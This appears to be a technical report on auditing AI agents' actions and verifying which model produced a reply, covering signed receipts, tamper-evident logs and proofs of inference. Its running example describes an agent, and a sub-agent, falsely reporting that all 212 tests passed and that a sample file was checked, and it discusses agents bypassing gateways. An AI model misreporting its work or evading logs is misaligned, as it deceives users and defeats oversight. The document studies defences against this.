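In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a general design for outside services of this kind. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. SCITT was designed for software supply chains, where a company might want to prove that it published a security review of a program, but it can handle other signed statements too.

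1. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service.
2. The service verifies the signature and checks the statement against its published admission rules.
3. If the statement passes, the service adds it to an append-only log.
4. The service returns a signed inclusion proof, which anyone who trusts the service's public key can check without going online.

SCITT calls this proof a receipt, while the proposals for agents' logs use that word for a signed record of one action. A harness could submit a hash of its log as a SCITT statement, so the service would never receive the log's contents.

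Birkholz and colleagues require that nobody can modify, delete or reorder registered statements, and that everyone with access sees the same sequence. Auditors must also be able to repeat the service's admission checks. The SCITT architecture lets each service choose the technology that provides these properties and doesn't require consistency proofs, so a user would need to find out how a particular service prevents split views. Issuers can register the same statement with several services, so a user can also rely on more than one.

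Issuers can choose which statements to register, so Birkholz and colleagues advise users to reject any statement that lacks a proof of registration from a service they trust. For agents, this rule would mean rejecting any unregistered session log, but it would not reveal a session that the operator never mentioned.

SCITT is a Proposed Standard, which means it has received public review and represents the consensus of the IETF community. It does not define what a record of an agent's action should contain.

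### Proposed formats for agents' records

Farley, Dembowski and Sahu each propose such a format in an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit. Each version of a draft is valid for at most six months, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as work in progress. These three are individual drafts, not IETF standards. They would not become standards even if the IETF published them in their present form, because all three are intended as "Informational" documents.

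| Draft | What a record contains | What the link to the previous record covers | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farley, version 01 | mainly whether a policy allowed a tool call | the whole record, including its signature | 27 October 2026 |
| Dembowski, version 00 | the action, its status, and optional hashes of its input and result | the record without its signature | 22 October 2026 |
| Sahu, version 00 | the action, its details, and whether it succeeded | the exact stored line, including its signature | 17 February 2027 |

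Sahu's draft refers to a later version of Farley's draft, numbered 02. The links differ enough that software written to check one format would report errors in another, even if nobody had changed the log. The link is also optional in Farley's format.

The contents matter more to someone checking a final report. For the 212-test session, a basic record in Farley's format might show only that the policy allowed the agent to use the test tool. Dembowski's format could include a hash of the test output, which an auditor who had the output could use to confirm that it was genuine. Sahu's format has a field for details, which could hold the number of tests. Sahu advises developers to record counts and hashes there, but not message texts or file contents, because auditors may keep and share the records for years.

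Sahu lists other drafts with overlapping aims. Marques adapts signed records for regulatory use, while Msebenzi and Sharif each propose a chained record format. Toraman, Mih and Emirdag build on SCITT, and Emirdag adds an independent custodian for the log. Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe an architecture for auditing agents without specifying a record format. According to their file names, all these drafts are individual submissions. Sahu reasonably takes the number of similar proposals as evidence of a real need, but it also means that developers do not yet have a common format to adopt.

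An IETF working group is drafting AIMS, which covers how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. In September 2026 the draft required implementations to keep tamper-evident audit records, but it is unfinished and creates no legal duty. Zhao points out that the minimum fields for these records include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A record could therefore meet the minimum without showing that the agent had emailed Dana.

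### Entries that were false from the start

A false entry can pass all these checks, just as it can carry a valid signature. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. Registering these records with an outside service would not have exposed the false records either, because SCITT registration proves only that a particular issuer made a statement.

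A tamper-evident log therefore preserves both true and false entries, but it keeps the operator from correcting a false one later without detection. If a harness records "email sent" and the mail server's log shows no such message, the false entry will still be there for an auditor to compare with the server's log.

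## Who besides the assistant can vouch for an action?

An auditor can use a mail server's log to catch a false "email sent" entry because the harness doesn't write that log. The auditor therefore needs to know who wrote each entry, what they could see, and who else could have used their signing key.

Four parties other than the model could issue a receipt, in the sense of a signed record of one action.

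| Issuer | What it sees | Whom the auditor must trust | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness | tool calls and their results | whoever runs the harness | it records a call wrongly, or misses what a command does once it starts |
| A gateway that calls must pass through | the calls sent through it, and the replies | whoever runs the gateway, often the same company | the agent finds a way around it |
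| The service acted on | the calls it received and what it did in response | the service | it won't sign, or it signs a false receipt |
| The user's own device | programs started and files opened on that device | whoever has administrator rights there | the agent runs elsewhere, or gains those rights |

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) reviews seven existing designs for agent receipts. In most of them, the signing key belongs to the agent, its platform or the company operating it. Pipelock, for example, is a gateway that runs as a separate process beside the agent, which keeps the key away from the agent but not from the operating company. Pipelock's developers list signing by an independent party only as a future plan.

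Figuera also describes a proposal by Jing Zhang to keep the log in the core of the operating system on the owner's hardware. Such a log could show whether anything opened the sample file in the 212-test session, even if the agent had used a script to do it. But it would show little about an agent that runs on a company's servers. It would also be weak evidence in a dispute between the user and the developer, because the user controls the device and could alter what it records.

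### Receipts signed beside the agent

The wrapper that Gupta places between the model and its tools produces a receipt with six fields:

*R* = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, *t*, *σ*⟩.

| Field | Contents | For the test run in the 212-test session |
|---|---|---|
| id | a unique identifier for the action | a label that the final report could cite |
| tool | the name or address of the tool | the command line |
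| args_hash | a hash of the input | a hash of the test command, including its filter |
| result_hash | a hash of what the tool returned | a hash of the output showing 40 passes |
| *t* | the time of the action | when the tests ran |
| *σ* | a digital signature | the signing service's signature |

When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper hashes the input, forwards the call and hashes the result. It sends the details to a signing service on the same machine, then stores the signed receipt locally and in a shared log. Other software compares the log with a written specification of what the agent may do.

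The receipt doesn't contain the number 40, so an auditor needs the command and its output to compare with the hashes. Without them, the auditor could still hash some likely commands, with and without a filter, and look for a match. This works because test commands are short and predictable, but the same guessing could also reveal a short secret that had been hashed. The receipt also has no field for which agent made the call, so an auditor couldn't use it to tell a main agent from its sub-agents.

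Gupta's design addresses an agent that deceives its user or tries to alter its logs, but it assumes the signing service can be trusted, and an operator who controls that service can sign anything. Gupta writes that an agent "cannot perform an undetected operation", yet the agent's actions could be perfectly reconstructed from the receipts in only 85% of test episodes, and Gupta doesn't explain the other 15%. Gupta reports that the design added less than 6.5% to running time on average over 150 episodes. The results need checking because the false-alarm rate is below 7% in the text but 9% in the table.

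### Receipts signed by the service

Figuera's protocol, Sello, moves the signing key to the service that receives the call. It distinguishes the agent's owner, who wants to know what the agent did, from the operator, who runs it and may have reason to hide something.

1. The agent presents an authorisation token, which contains the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
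2. The service checks the token and then carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with an identifier derived from the token, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and submits it to a public append-only log.
5. The log returns a proof that it contains the receipt.

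To reconstruct what the agent did, the owner hashes the token and looks up every receipt filed under that hash in the logs. The owner's software checks each log proof and each service's signature, then decrypts the receipts. For the email to Dana, the owner would find a receipt from the mail service containing a hash of the message and a hash of the service's reply, "queued".

The threat model is much stronger than Gupta's. An adversary may control the agent, the machine it runs on, the network and all the operator's own logs, but still can't forge a receipt without a service's signing key. If someone steals a key, the service announces when it stopped being valid, and owners reject any receipt that the log received from then on. They use the log's time because a thief can put a false date in a receipt but can't change when the log received it. Forged receipts that the log received before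 the cut-off still pass.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. Figuera simulated the log inside the same program, so these figures exclude the time needed to reach a real one. A service could hide that delay by replying to the agent before submitting the receipt, but a crash between the two steps could lose the receipt.

Sello would cover very little of the 212-test session because the agent edited a file and ran tests on a local machine, with no outside service to sign for either action. A user who wanted independent evidence could have a hosted testing service run the suite and sign the result. Bookings, payments and messages already involve an outside service that could sign for them.

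But few of those services have a reason to sign, and Figuera says Sello has no adoption in 2026. He suggests that regulators could require receipts, that payment systems could pay only services that issue them, or that customers could pay more for such services. Linking receipts to payment seems the most practical option because it gives services an immediate reason to issue them, but it would not help with unpaid actions such as sending an email.

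### When does a missing receipt prove anything?

An auditor rejects the claims "ran all 212 tests" and "checked the sample file" because the log lacks the entries those actions would have left. With Sello, a missing receipt proves little, because an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves none. A log could also return only ten of its twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. To guard against such omissions, Figuera suggests that owners download the whole log, that services submit receipts to several logs, or that the log sign a statement that its answer is complete. None of these would reveal actions under a second token that the owner doesn't know about.

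Keita and Homan define a property called agent nonrepudiation that makes the scope of a log explicit. It starts with a designation *D*, a rule for which actions need an entry, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the creation of sub-agents. A system has the property with respect to *D* if every action *x* that took place with *D*(*x*) = 1 has an entry that fixes three things:

- which agent acted
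- the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- the action's position in the session.

If anyone, including the agent or its operator, later denies or changes one of these entries, a checker will reject the record and locate the altered entry. A log can be complete for tool calls but incomplete for file writes, so an auditor should read *D* before drawing conclusions from a gap.

Completeness must also hold "by construction", meaning that no designated action can take effect before its entry exists. Telling the agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because a bug could skip the entry. In K-Veritas, Keita and Homan's software, an outside server signs *D* at the start of the session. A hook at the point where each agent calls its tools then records every designated action before it takes effect, and the server signs the final hash. Keita and Homan report no measurements of how much this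 slows an agent down.

An entry written before an action can't include its result, so the harness has to add the result later. If the machine crashes in between, the log will show an action that may never have happened. An entry for Dana's email with no result would prove only that the agent was about to send it.

### Giving the credentials to one component

A design in Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, makes completeness depend on who holds the passwords and access keys. The agent proposes an action, a gateway allows or denies it, an "effector" carries it out, and a recorder keeps the log. Rhodes and Kang prove that the log is complete under four conditions:

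1. Lasting changes inside a declared boundary require the effector's credentials.
2. Before each change, the effector must send a record to the recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement.
3. No other credentials can make lasting changes inside the boundary.
4. Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

Every lasting change *m* then has an entry *e* that the recorder sealed before the change took effect:

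Seal(*e*) < Commit(*m*).

The agent can't make a change without leaving a log entry, because every change must go through the effector, and the effector can't proceed without an acknowledgement that only the recorder can sign. For example, if only the effector has the mail password, the agent can't email Dana without leaving an entry. Relying on this design is better than assuming that a log is complete, because a security team can check who holds which credentials.

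Rhodes and Kang also bound the chance that their checker accepts a record that misrepresents what happened. Assuming that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder, it is at most

negligible + *ε*_tc + *ε*_dep + *ε*_clock.

The first term covers forged signatures and broken hashes. The other three are the chances that the log missed a change, that an action relied on an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. The paper gives no values for them because they depend on how well a company manages its systems. *ε*_tc is likely to matter most to an auditor.

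Both authors work at AlphaBitCore, a company whose engineers contributed to the design, and the paper reports no independent test. Their single-machine prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which was 66% of the time for one quick action and 4% for a batch of 50. It rejected every trace in which they had altered entries or skipped the gateway's approval. These faults were all visible in the trace, so the experiment doesn't show how often an action would go unlogged.

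The credentials argument is weakest when an agent can get the same result another way. For example, it may find an access key in a settings file, or use a browser where the user is already logged in. Rhodes and Kang count leaked credentials as part of *ε*_tc and exclude physical side channels outside the boundary, such as signals from the hardware.

The proof also covers only lasting changes. Opening the sample file changes nothing, and a test run may change nothing either, so a log could omit both and still meet all four conditions. Missing entries would therefore not refute either of the agent's two false claims. The same reasoning would apply to reading if the agent could open files only through a component that recorded each access, but coding agents read files constantly and usually have direct access to the folder.

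Code that the agent writes and runs causes a similar problem. The log may contain one entry for starting a script that edits ten files and runs the whole test suite. K-Veritas's hook detects only the call that starts the script, so a designation that includes file writes would need help from the operating system. In Rhodes and Kang's design, the script would have to run in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it couldn't change files or reach outside services except through the effector.

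Sub-agents are easier to audit if they use the same recorder as the main agent. Keita and Homan require each entry to name the agent that acted, and each entry for a new sub-agent to include that sub-agent's identifier. An auditor can then work out which agent started each sub-agent, and find the one that ran 40 tests and told the main agent that all had passed. But if the sub-agent runs on another company's system with its own credentials, the main agent's log will contain only the request and the answer. Sello's receipts identify agents by their tokens, so two agents that share a token look like one.

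### What mutual logs can expose

A harness and a service can also keep records that can be checked against each other. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes such a system for computers run by organisations that may not trust one another. Each computer logs the messages it sends and receives. The sender attaches a signed hash of its log to every message, and the receiver logs the message and replies with a signed hash of its own log.

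Suppose a harness sent a mail service a signed hash of its log entry along with the email to Dana, and the mail service returned a signed reply. If the operator later deleted the harness's entry, the hash held by the mail service would expose the deletion. If the mail service denied receiving the message, the harness could produce the signed reply. Other computers would act as witnesses, collecting the signed hashes to detect whether either party had shown different versions of its log to different people. They would also run the logged inputs through a reference copy of the software and compare its output with the log.

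PeerReview marks a computer as "exposed" only if there is proof that it broke the rules. A computer that doesn't answer is marked "suspected", because the message may only be late, and the label is removed once it responds. An auditor could treat a missing acknowledgement from the mail service the same way.

Some faults leave no evidence for an audit to find. A weather station can report a light breeze as a gale and keep a log that matches its messages. Similarly, if a test machine reports 212 passes and nobody else saw the run, an audit can't confirm the result. PeerReview also can't expose a fault if only computers that cover for each other have evidence of it, but it can catch an accomplice whose own messages to an honest computer break the rules.

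If the operator and the mail service agree to invent an email, all their signatures will still be valid. To detect such collusion, Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, since a real email should also leave a record at Dana's mail provider. He presents this as an extra safeguard, not a guarantee, and it fails if every service involved colludes.

PeerReview's replay step doesn't suit language models, because it requires software that always gives the same output for the same input. An auditor could instead replay the harness, using the model's logged replies as inputs, to check that the harness passed on each call correctly. PeerReview also needs at least one honest party among each computer and its witnesses. It can handle only hundreds of computers if it must catch every detectable fault, but many more if a small chance of missing one is acceptable.

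### Proof from a website that doesn't sign

A user can sometimes get evidence from a website that doesn't support agent receipts. Browsers and websites encrypt their traffic with TLS, a protocol in which the website proves its identity at the start of a session and both sides then use the same secret keys. A user can't prove to anyone else what the website sent just by saving the session, because the user had the keys needed to forge it.

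Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, solve this by splitting a key. In the simplest version, the user's software and a verifier act together as one client. Each holds part of the key that authenticates messages, and only the website has the whole key:

*k*_website = *k*_user + *k*_verifier.

The user's software requests the page with the verifier's help, in what looks like an ordinary visit to the website. It then commits to the encrypted reply by sending the verifier a copy. The verifier reveals its part of the key only after receiving this copy. The software could not have forged the reply earlier because it lacked that part of the key, and it can't change the reply afterwards because the verifier has the copy.

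The user can reveal one part of the page and hide the rest, or prove a fact such as "the balance is above $1,000" without giving the balance. Revealing only a fragment also makes a different kind of fraud possible. In one of the paper's examples, Bob sends his bank a message containing the text "balance: $5000", opens his messages in the same session, and reveals only those words to pass them off as his account balance. DECO prevents this by also proving where the fragment sits in the page's structure. Without that proof, an agent could save a draft that says "delivered to Dana" and present that line as the mail service's own status message.

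Over a long-distance connection using the older TLS 1.2, DECO took 2.85 seconds to set up a session and 2.52 seconds to make the request. Proofs for the paper's example applications took another 3 to 13 seconds. TLSNotary, an open-source project, also splits the session keys. In benchmarks from TLSNotary (2025), a reply of about 10 kilobytes took around 5 seconds, or 10 in a browser. A TLSNotary (2026) release was 8% to 16% faster on realistic connections. These delays are too long for every tool call but acceptable for one important check.

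TLSNotary also has a faster mode, in which the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the user and the website. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, an attacker who can redirect the verifier's connection to an impostor website can fool the verifier. In May 2026, the roadmap from PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, listed a production release for the second half of the year. Work on full support for TLS 1.3, the newer version of the protocol, was on hold.

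These proofs convince only a verifier who took part in the session, as TLSNotary (2026) explains. An auditor who arrives later has to trust that verifier, usually a third party called a notary. If the notary and the user's software collude, they can produce a false proof, so TLSNotary suggests requiring signed data from several notaries. A proof also shows only that a website sent the data, which may be wrong.

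For the email to Dana, it would be best to send the message normally and then use such a proof to record the "Sent" folder. If the proof fails, the user can safely reload that page.

### Privacy

The parties that see the most also collect the most private information. A gateway may handle whole emails, and a device that records every opened file also records what the user does without the agent. K-Veritas sends only hashes to its outside server, but the auditor still needs the original text to check most statements.

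Sello encrypts its receipts but leaves some information public, including which service signed each one and the hash of the agent's token. Anyone reading the log can group receipts by token and see which services an agent used. Every service the agent calls also receives the token, so a mail provider could find out which bank a customer's agent had contacted. Giving the agent a separate token for each service would prevent this, but the owner would have more tokens to keep track of. Losing the decryption key would make all the owner's past receipts unreadable.

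### What each receipt would settle

The table applies the four kinds of evidence to the 212-test session. It assumes that the auditor has the text behind any hashes.

| Claim | Harness or gateway | Service acted on | User's device | Proof from a website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the code | yes, if the edit went through it | only if a hosted service stores the code | yes | only if a website shows the change |
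| The bug is gone | no | no | no | no |
| The agent ran all 212 tests | refutes it if there was no other way to run tests | only if a hosted service ran them | refutes it if the device records every program and its options | only if a website shows the run |
| All 212 tests pass | no | no | no | no |
| The agent checked the sample file | refutes it if there was no other way to read files | no | refutes it if the device records every file opened | no |
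| The agent handed over the email | yes, from the reply "queued" | yes | shows a connection to the mail service | yes, from the "Sent" folder |
| Dana has the email | no | only from Dana's mail provider | no | only if Dana proves what her inbox shows |

No receipt can establish that all 212 tests pass, because 172 of them never ran. A hosted service could settle that claim by running the full suite on the edited code and signing the results. The signed results would still not show that the agent had run the tests before writing its report.

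## Can it be proved which model ran and what it computed?

Most agents use a model that runs on a provider's servers, and the harness receives only the text that comes back. Even if the harness logs that text correctly and registers its hash with a witness, nobody outside the provider knows what produced it. The provider could have substituted a cheaper model, in which case a misreport rate measured on the advertised model would be a poor guide to the session. It could also have secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as "do not mention skipped checks", or changed "40 tests" to "212 tests" in the reply.

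Some changes are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept its models from outputting the most likely words. Answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The paper also cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. At some of these companies, the model's tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version.

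### What a user can detect from outside

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) tested whether a customer who sees only a provider's replies could detect that the provider had substituted another model. The hardest case was quantization, where the provider rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory and money. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style had earlier told different models apart about 98% of the time, but they told a model from its quantized version only about 50% of the time, about as well as guessing.

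Asking the model for its name worked no better. The answers gave the model's family and developer but almost never its correct size or precision, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changed them. Benchmark scores also barely distinguished Llama 3 70B, which scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, from its quantized version, which scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise the benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

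Statistical tests compare many replies from the provider with many from a trusted copy of the model. When the provider used a quantized version for only a fifth of requests, the test Cai and colleagues tried flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this tactic with a newer test that estimates what share of requests a reseller sends to another model.

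Log probabilities, the model's scores for each possible next word, give a much stronger signal, but the auditor needs a copy of the model to compare them with. Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven services in March 2025 and found that four did not provide log probabilities. They concluded that no software test available to customers was reliable against a determined provider. The three methods below all need either evidence from the provider or a verifier with the weights.

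### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Running a trained model is called inference. A proof of inference shows that a reply *y* satisfies

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *F* is the model's exact procedure, *W* its weights, *x* the whole input and *r* the random seed used to choose words. The proof is zero-knowledge if checking it reveals nothing about the values the provider wants to hide, normally the weights.

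The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them. The root of a Merkle tree can serve as one. For each request, the provider runs the model, commits to the intermediate results, and produces a proof that every step follows from the one before. In the design by Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, which proves each layer of the model separately, the verifier makes four checks:

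1. The commitment to the weights is the one announced for this model.
2. The proof for each layer is valid.
3. The hash of each layer's output equals the hash of the next layer's input.
4. The last hash matches the reply.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A protocol called sumcheck lets the verifier check such sums without adding them up. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add up to 10. We can treat them as values of a function *f*, with *f*(0,0) = 3, *f*(0,1) = 1, *f*(1,0) = 4 and *f*(1,1) = 2. The formula *f*(*X*,*Y*) = 3 + *X* − 2*Y* gives these four values and also defines *f* for other inputs.

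The provider adds the formula's values at *Y* = 0 and *Y* = 1 and sends the result, the line 4 + 2*X*. The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10. It then picks a random number, say *X* = 5, where the line equals 14. To justify 14, the provider sends 8 − 2*Y*, whose values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 6, which add up to 14. The verifier picks *Y* = 3, gets 2, and asks the provider to open the commitment at the point (5,3). The formula gives 3 + 5 − 6 = 2, so the claim passes.

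A provider that claimed 11 would have to send a false first line. Two different lines meet at most at one point, so a random *X* almost certainly leaves the provider with another false claim to defend, which the last step exposes. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In practice, the software derives the random numbers by hashing what the provider has sent so far, which turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check later.

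Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime, where a sum that grows too large wraps round to a small number. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore also has to bound every sum, since a provider could otherwise change the computation and still pass. For steps that aren't sums, such as the exponentials a model uses to weigh words, the prover puts all allowed pairs of inputs and outputs in a table and proves that each pair it used is there. Wang's tables have 65,536 rows.

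### What a proof costs

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, attribute the heavy computing demands of these proofs mainly to the amount of data. The prover has to account for every intermediate value, and it works with whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits on hardware built for fast, low-precision arithmetic. For 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), Solberg's prover commits to about 600 billion numbers.

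The table combines performance figures that Xia and colleagues collected with those of two systems from November 2026, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve. The tests used different hardware, input lengths and security levels, so only large differences mean much.

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 124 million | about 0.7 s | CPU server |
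| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 270 million | about 0.7 s | CPU server |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.39 s | one A100 GPU |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.019 s | one H100 GPU |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.023 s | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 0.009 s | one H100 GPU |

The table's figure for zkLLM is an average over a single pass through 2,048 tokens, which took 803 seconds to prove. A single pass over the finished text gives the model's prediction at every position, so newer systems prove the whole reply at once. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, but that assumes a separate 803-second proof for each new token.

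Proving what a model computed still takes far more resources than running it. *zkComposer* (2026) measured 147.7 seconds for zkGPT to prove 64 tokens that took under a tenth of a second to generate, a ratio of about 1,600. Solberg reports a ratio between 41 and 50 and a cost of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives a ratio between 72 and 94 for FlashProve. With this much overhead, a provider could prove the final report of an important session but probably not every reply it sends.

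Checking a proof takes less computation than generating one. A FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to verify on an ordinary processor. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds. Attestable claims that its proofs are smaller and take less than a second to verify. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the company does not name its proof system, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it has not published its code.

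The provider can reduce the computation by proving only some layers, chosen after it has committed to all of them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied this to Llama 2 70B in a single run. The guarantee is weaker, because an auditor who checks 8 of 80 layers at random has only a one-in-ten chance of catching a provider that altered one layer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the computation further by checking only a path of individual values through the network. Committing to the values takes the provider about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of Llama 2 7B. But the method assumes that different models produce distinguishable values, which experiments can support but cryptography does not guarantee.

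### What the newest proofs cover

Sable and FlashProve prove what was computed by a modified version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary inference rounds fractions in ways that vary between machines. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies generated by ordinary inference matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. A provider that wants to prove its replies therefore has to serve the whole-number version, which gives users slightly different answers.

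The proof may also cover less than the full reply. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token per request. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard than requiring each to be the most likely one. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short. If so, a provider could end a report after "All tests passed" and omit "except the 172 I skipped". Sable proves where the reply ends, and it proves random word choices from a seed that depends on a number supplied by the client. Without the client's number, a provider could choose its own seeds, generate many reports and prove only the most flattering one.

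Sable does not hide the weights completely. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits open models. FlashProve does hide them, and its developers have checked the mathematical argument for this with Lean, a program for verifying proofs. According to Help Net Security, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree.

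Length is a bigger obstacle for agents. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens, and Solberg's longest test used 16,384, but a coding session can run to hundreds of thousands. The final report depends on everything in the model's context at the time of writing, so a proof that covered only the end of the context would leave out most of what the report was based on.

### Attestation by protected hardware

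Some processors can run software in a protected area designed to prevent even the machine's operator from reading or changing what is inside. The hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, about which software is running there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement that protects both an Intel processor and the graphics processors connected to it.

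1. As the software starts, the processor hashes it. The result is called a measurement.
2. The software creates a signing key inside the protected area.
3. The processor signs a "quote" containing the measurement, a hash of the new public key and a random number from the verifier, which shows that the quote is fresh. The graphics processor supplies a report of its own.
4. The verifier checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the measurement matches the expected software.
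5. The software signs each reply together with hashes of the prompt and the weights.

Without the last step, the verifier knows which program was running but can't link it to a particular reply. The program must also hash the weights itself, because it often loads them after the processor has taken the measurement. A measurement is only a hash, so it doesn't show what the code does. A program that adds hidden instructions to every prompt still produces a valid quote, so somebody has to read the code behind the measurement. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source software and a trustworthy way to publish the hashes of models.

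Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is a deployed example that handles requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a public append-only log, and the phone encrypts each request so that only servers attesting to listed software can read it. Apple designed the system for privacy, though. It prevents the phone from sending data to unlisted software, but it doesn't give the user a signed record that an auditor could later use to connect an answer with a model. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces Anthropic's research on using such hardware to protect its weights and its users' data.

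Attestation adds far less computing overhead than a proof. On an H100 graphics processor, Cai and colleagues found that protection reduced the output of an 8-billion-parameter model by 15% for a single request and by 3% for 64 simultaneous requests. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of chip. They also ran models of up to 70 billion parameters in the protected areas of ordinary processors.

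This approach requires trust in the manufacturers and in the physical security of the machines. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks in which someone with access to a server's memory hardware could extract secret keys and forge quotes. Audits are particularly vulnerable to such attacks because the provider being audited often controls the building that houses the servers.

### Recomputation by a verifier

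A verifier that has the weights can run the model again and compare the outputs, but they may differ even if nobody cheated. Computers round fractions after each step, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit, and a graphics processor changes the order of its additions depending on how busy it is. Even a tiny difference can change which word the model chooses, and the texts diverge from there. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, running the same prompt 1,000 times on the same software produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always took its most likely word.

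The verifier avoids this divergence by running the provider's finished text through the model instead of generating a new reply. It then compares the internal results at each position. This also saves time, since a model can process a text several times faster than it can generate one.

*TOPLOC* (2025) compares activations. The provider records the 128 largest values from the model's final hidden layer and encodes their positions and sizes in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes these values and accepts small differences. The paper reports that this method detected every change of model, prompt or precision it tested, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models did not work for small changes such as quantization.

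*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on computers its developers did not control, with TOPLOC used to check the outputs. Checking an output was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The verifier could reduce the work further by checking only a random sample, since contributors didn't know which outputs it would choose. Random checks work well against a provider that substitutes a model throughout, but they would probably miss one that edited one final report in a thousand.

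A more serious weakness of TOPLOC for this purpose is that its fingerprint doesn't show whether the model generated the text or only processed it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider can write any text, run the correct model over it, and record the activations. In the 212-test session, the provider could change "40" to "212" and produce a valid fingerprint for the edited report.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*. The software adds random noise *gᵢ*, multiplied by a setting *T* called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

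*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ*.

The noise comes from a seed that the provider and verifier share, so both should get almost the same totals. For each token the provider claims, the verifier calculates

*δ* = max *zᵢ* − *z*_claimed.

If the provider and the verifier picked the same token, *δ* is zero. Suppose the verifier's totals are 9.31 for "40" and 9.30 for "212", and the provider's text has "212". Then *δ* is 0.01, which could easily come from rounding. If the totals were 9.31 and 4.20, *δ* would be 5.11, which is too large to come from rounding. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages *δ* over many tokens, and compares the average with those from machines known to run the claimed model correctly.

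Over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected rounding of the weights to 4 bits with an AUROC above 99.9% after 300 tokens. Small changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different graphics processors. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between machines.

Averaging *δ* works well for detecting a quantized model, which causes small differences throughout the output, but much less well for detecting an edited report. If a provider replaces one number and lets the correct model continue from there, the later tokens will match, and the average may not reveal one large *δ* among hundreds of zeros. Karvonen and colleagues mention alternative scores that give more weight to rare, large gaps. An auditor of final reports should use one of those scores or read every passage where *δ* is large.

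Token-DiFR adds no overhead for the provider. A user can already apply it to open models by requesting the most likely word at each step, which requires no random seed. For a closed model, the provider would have to give the weights to an auditor it trusts.

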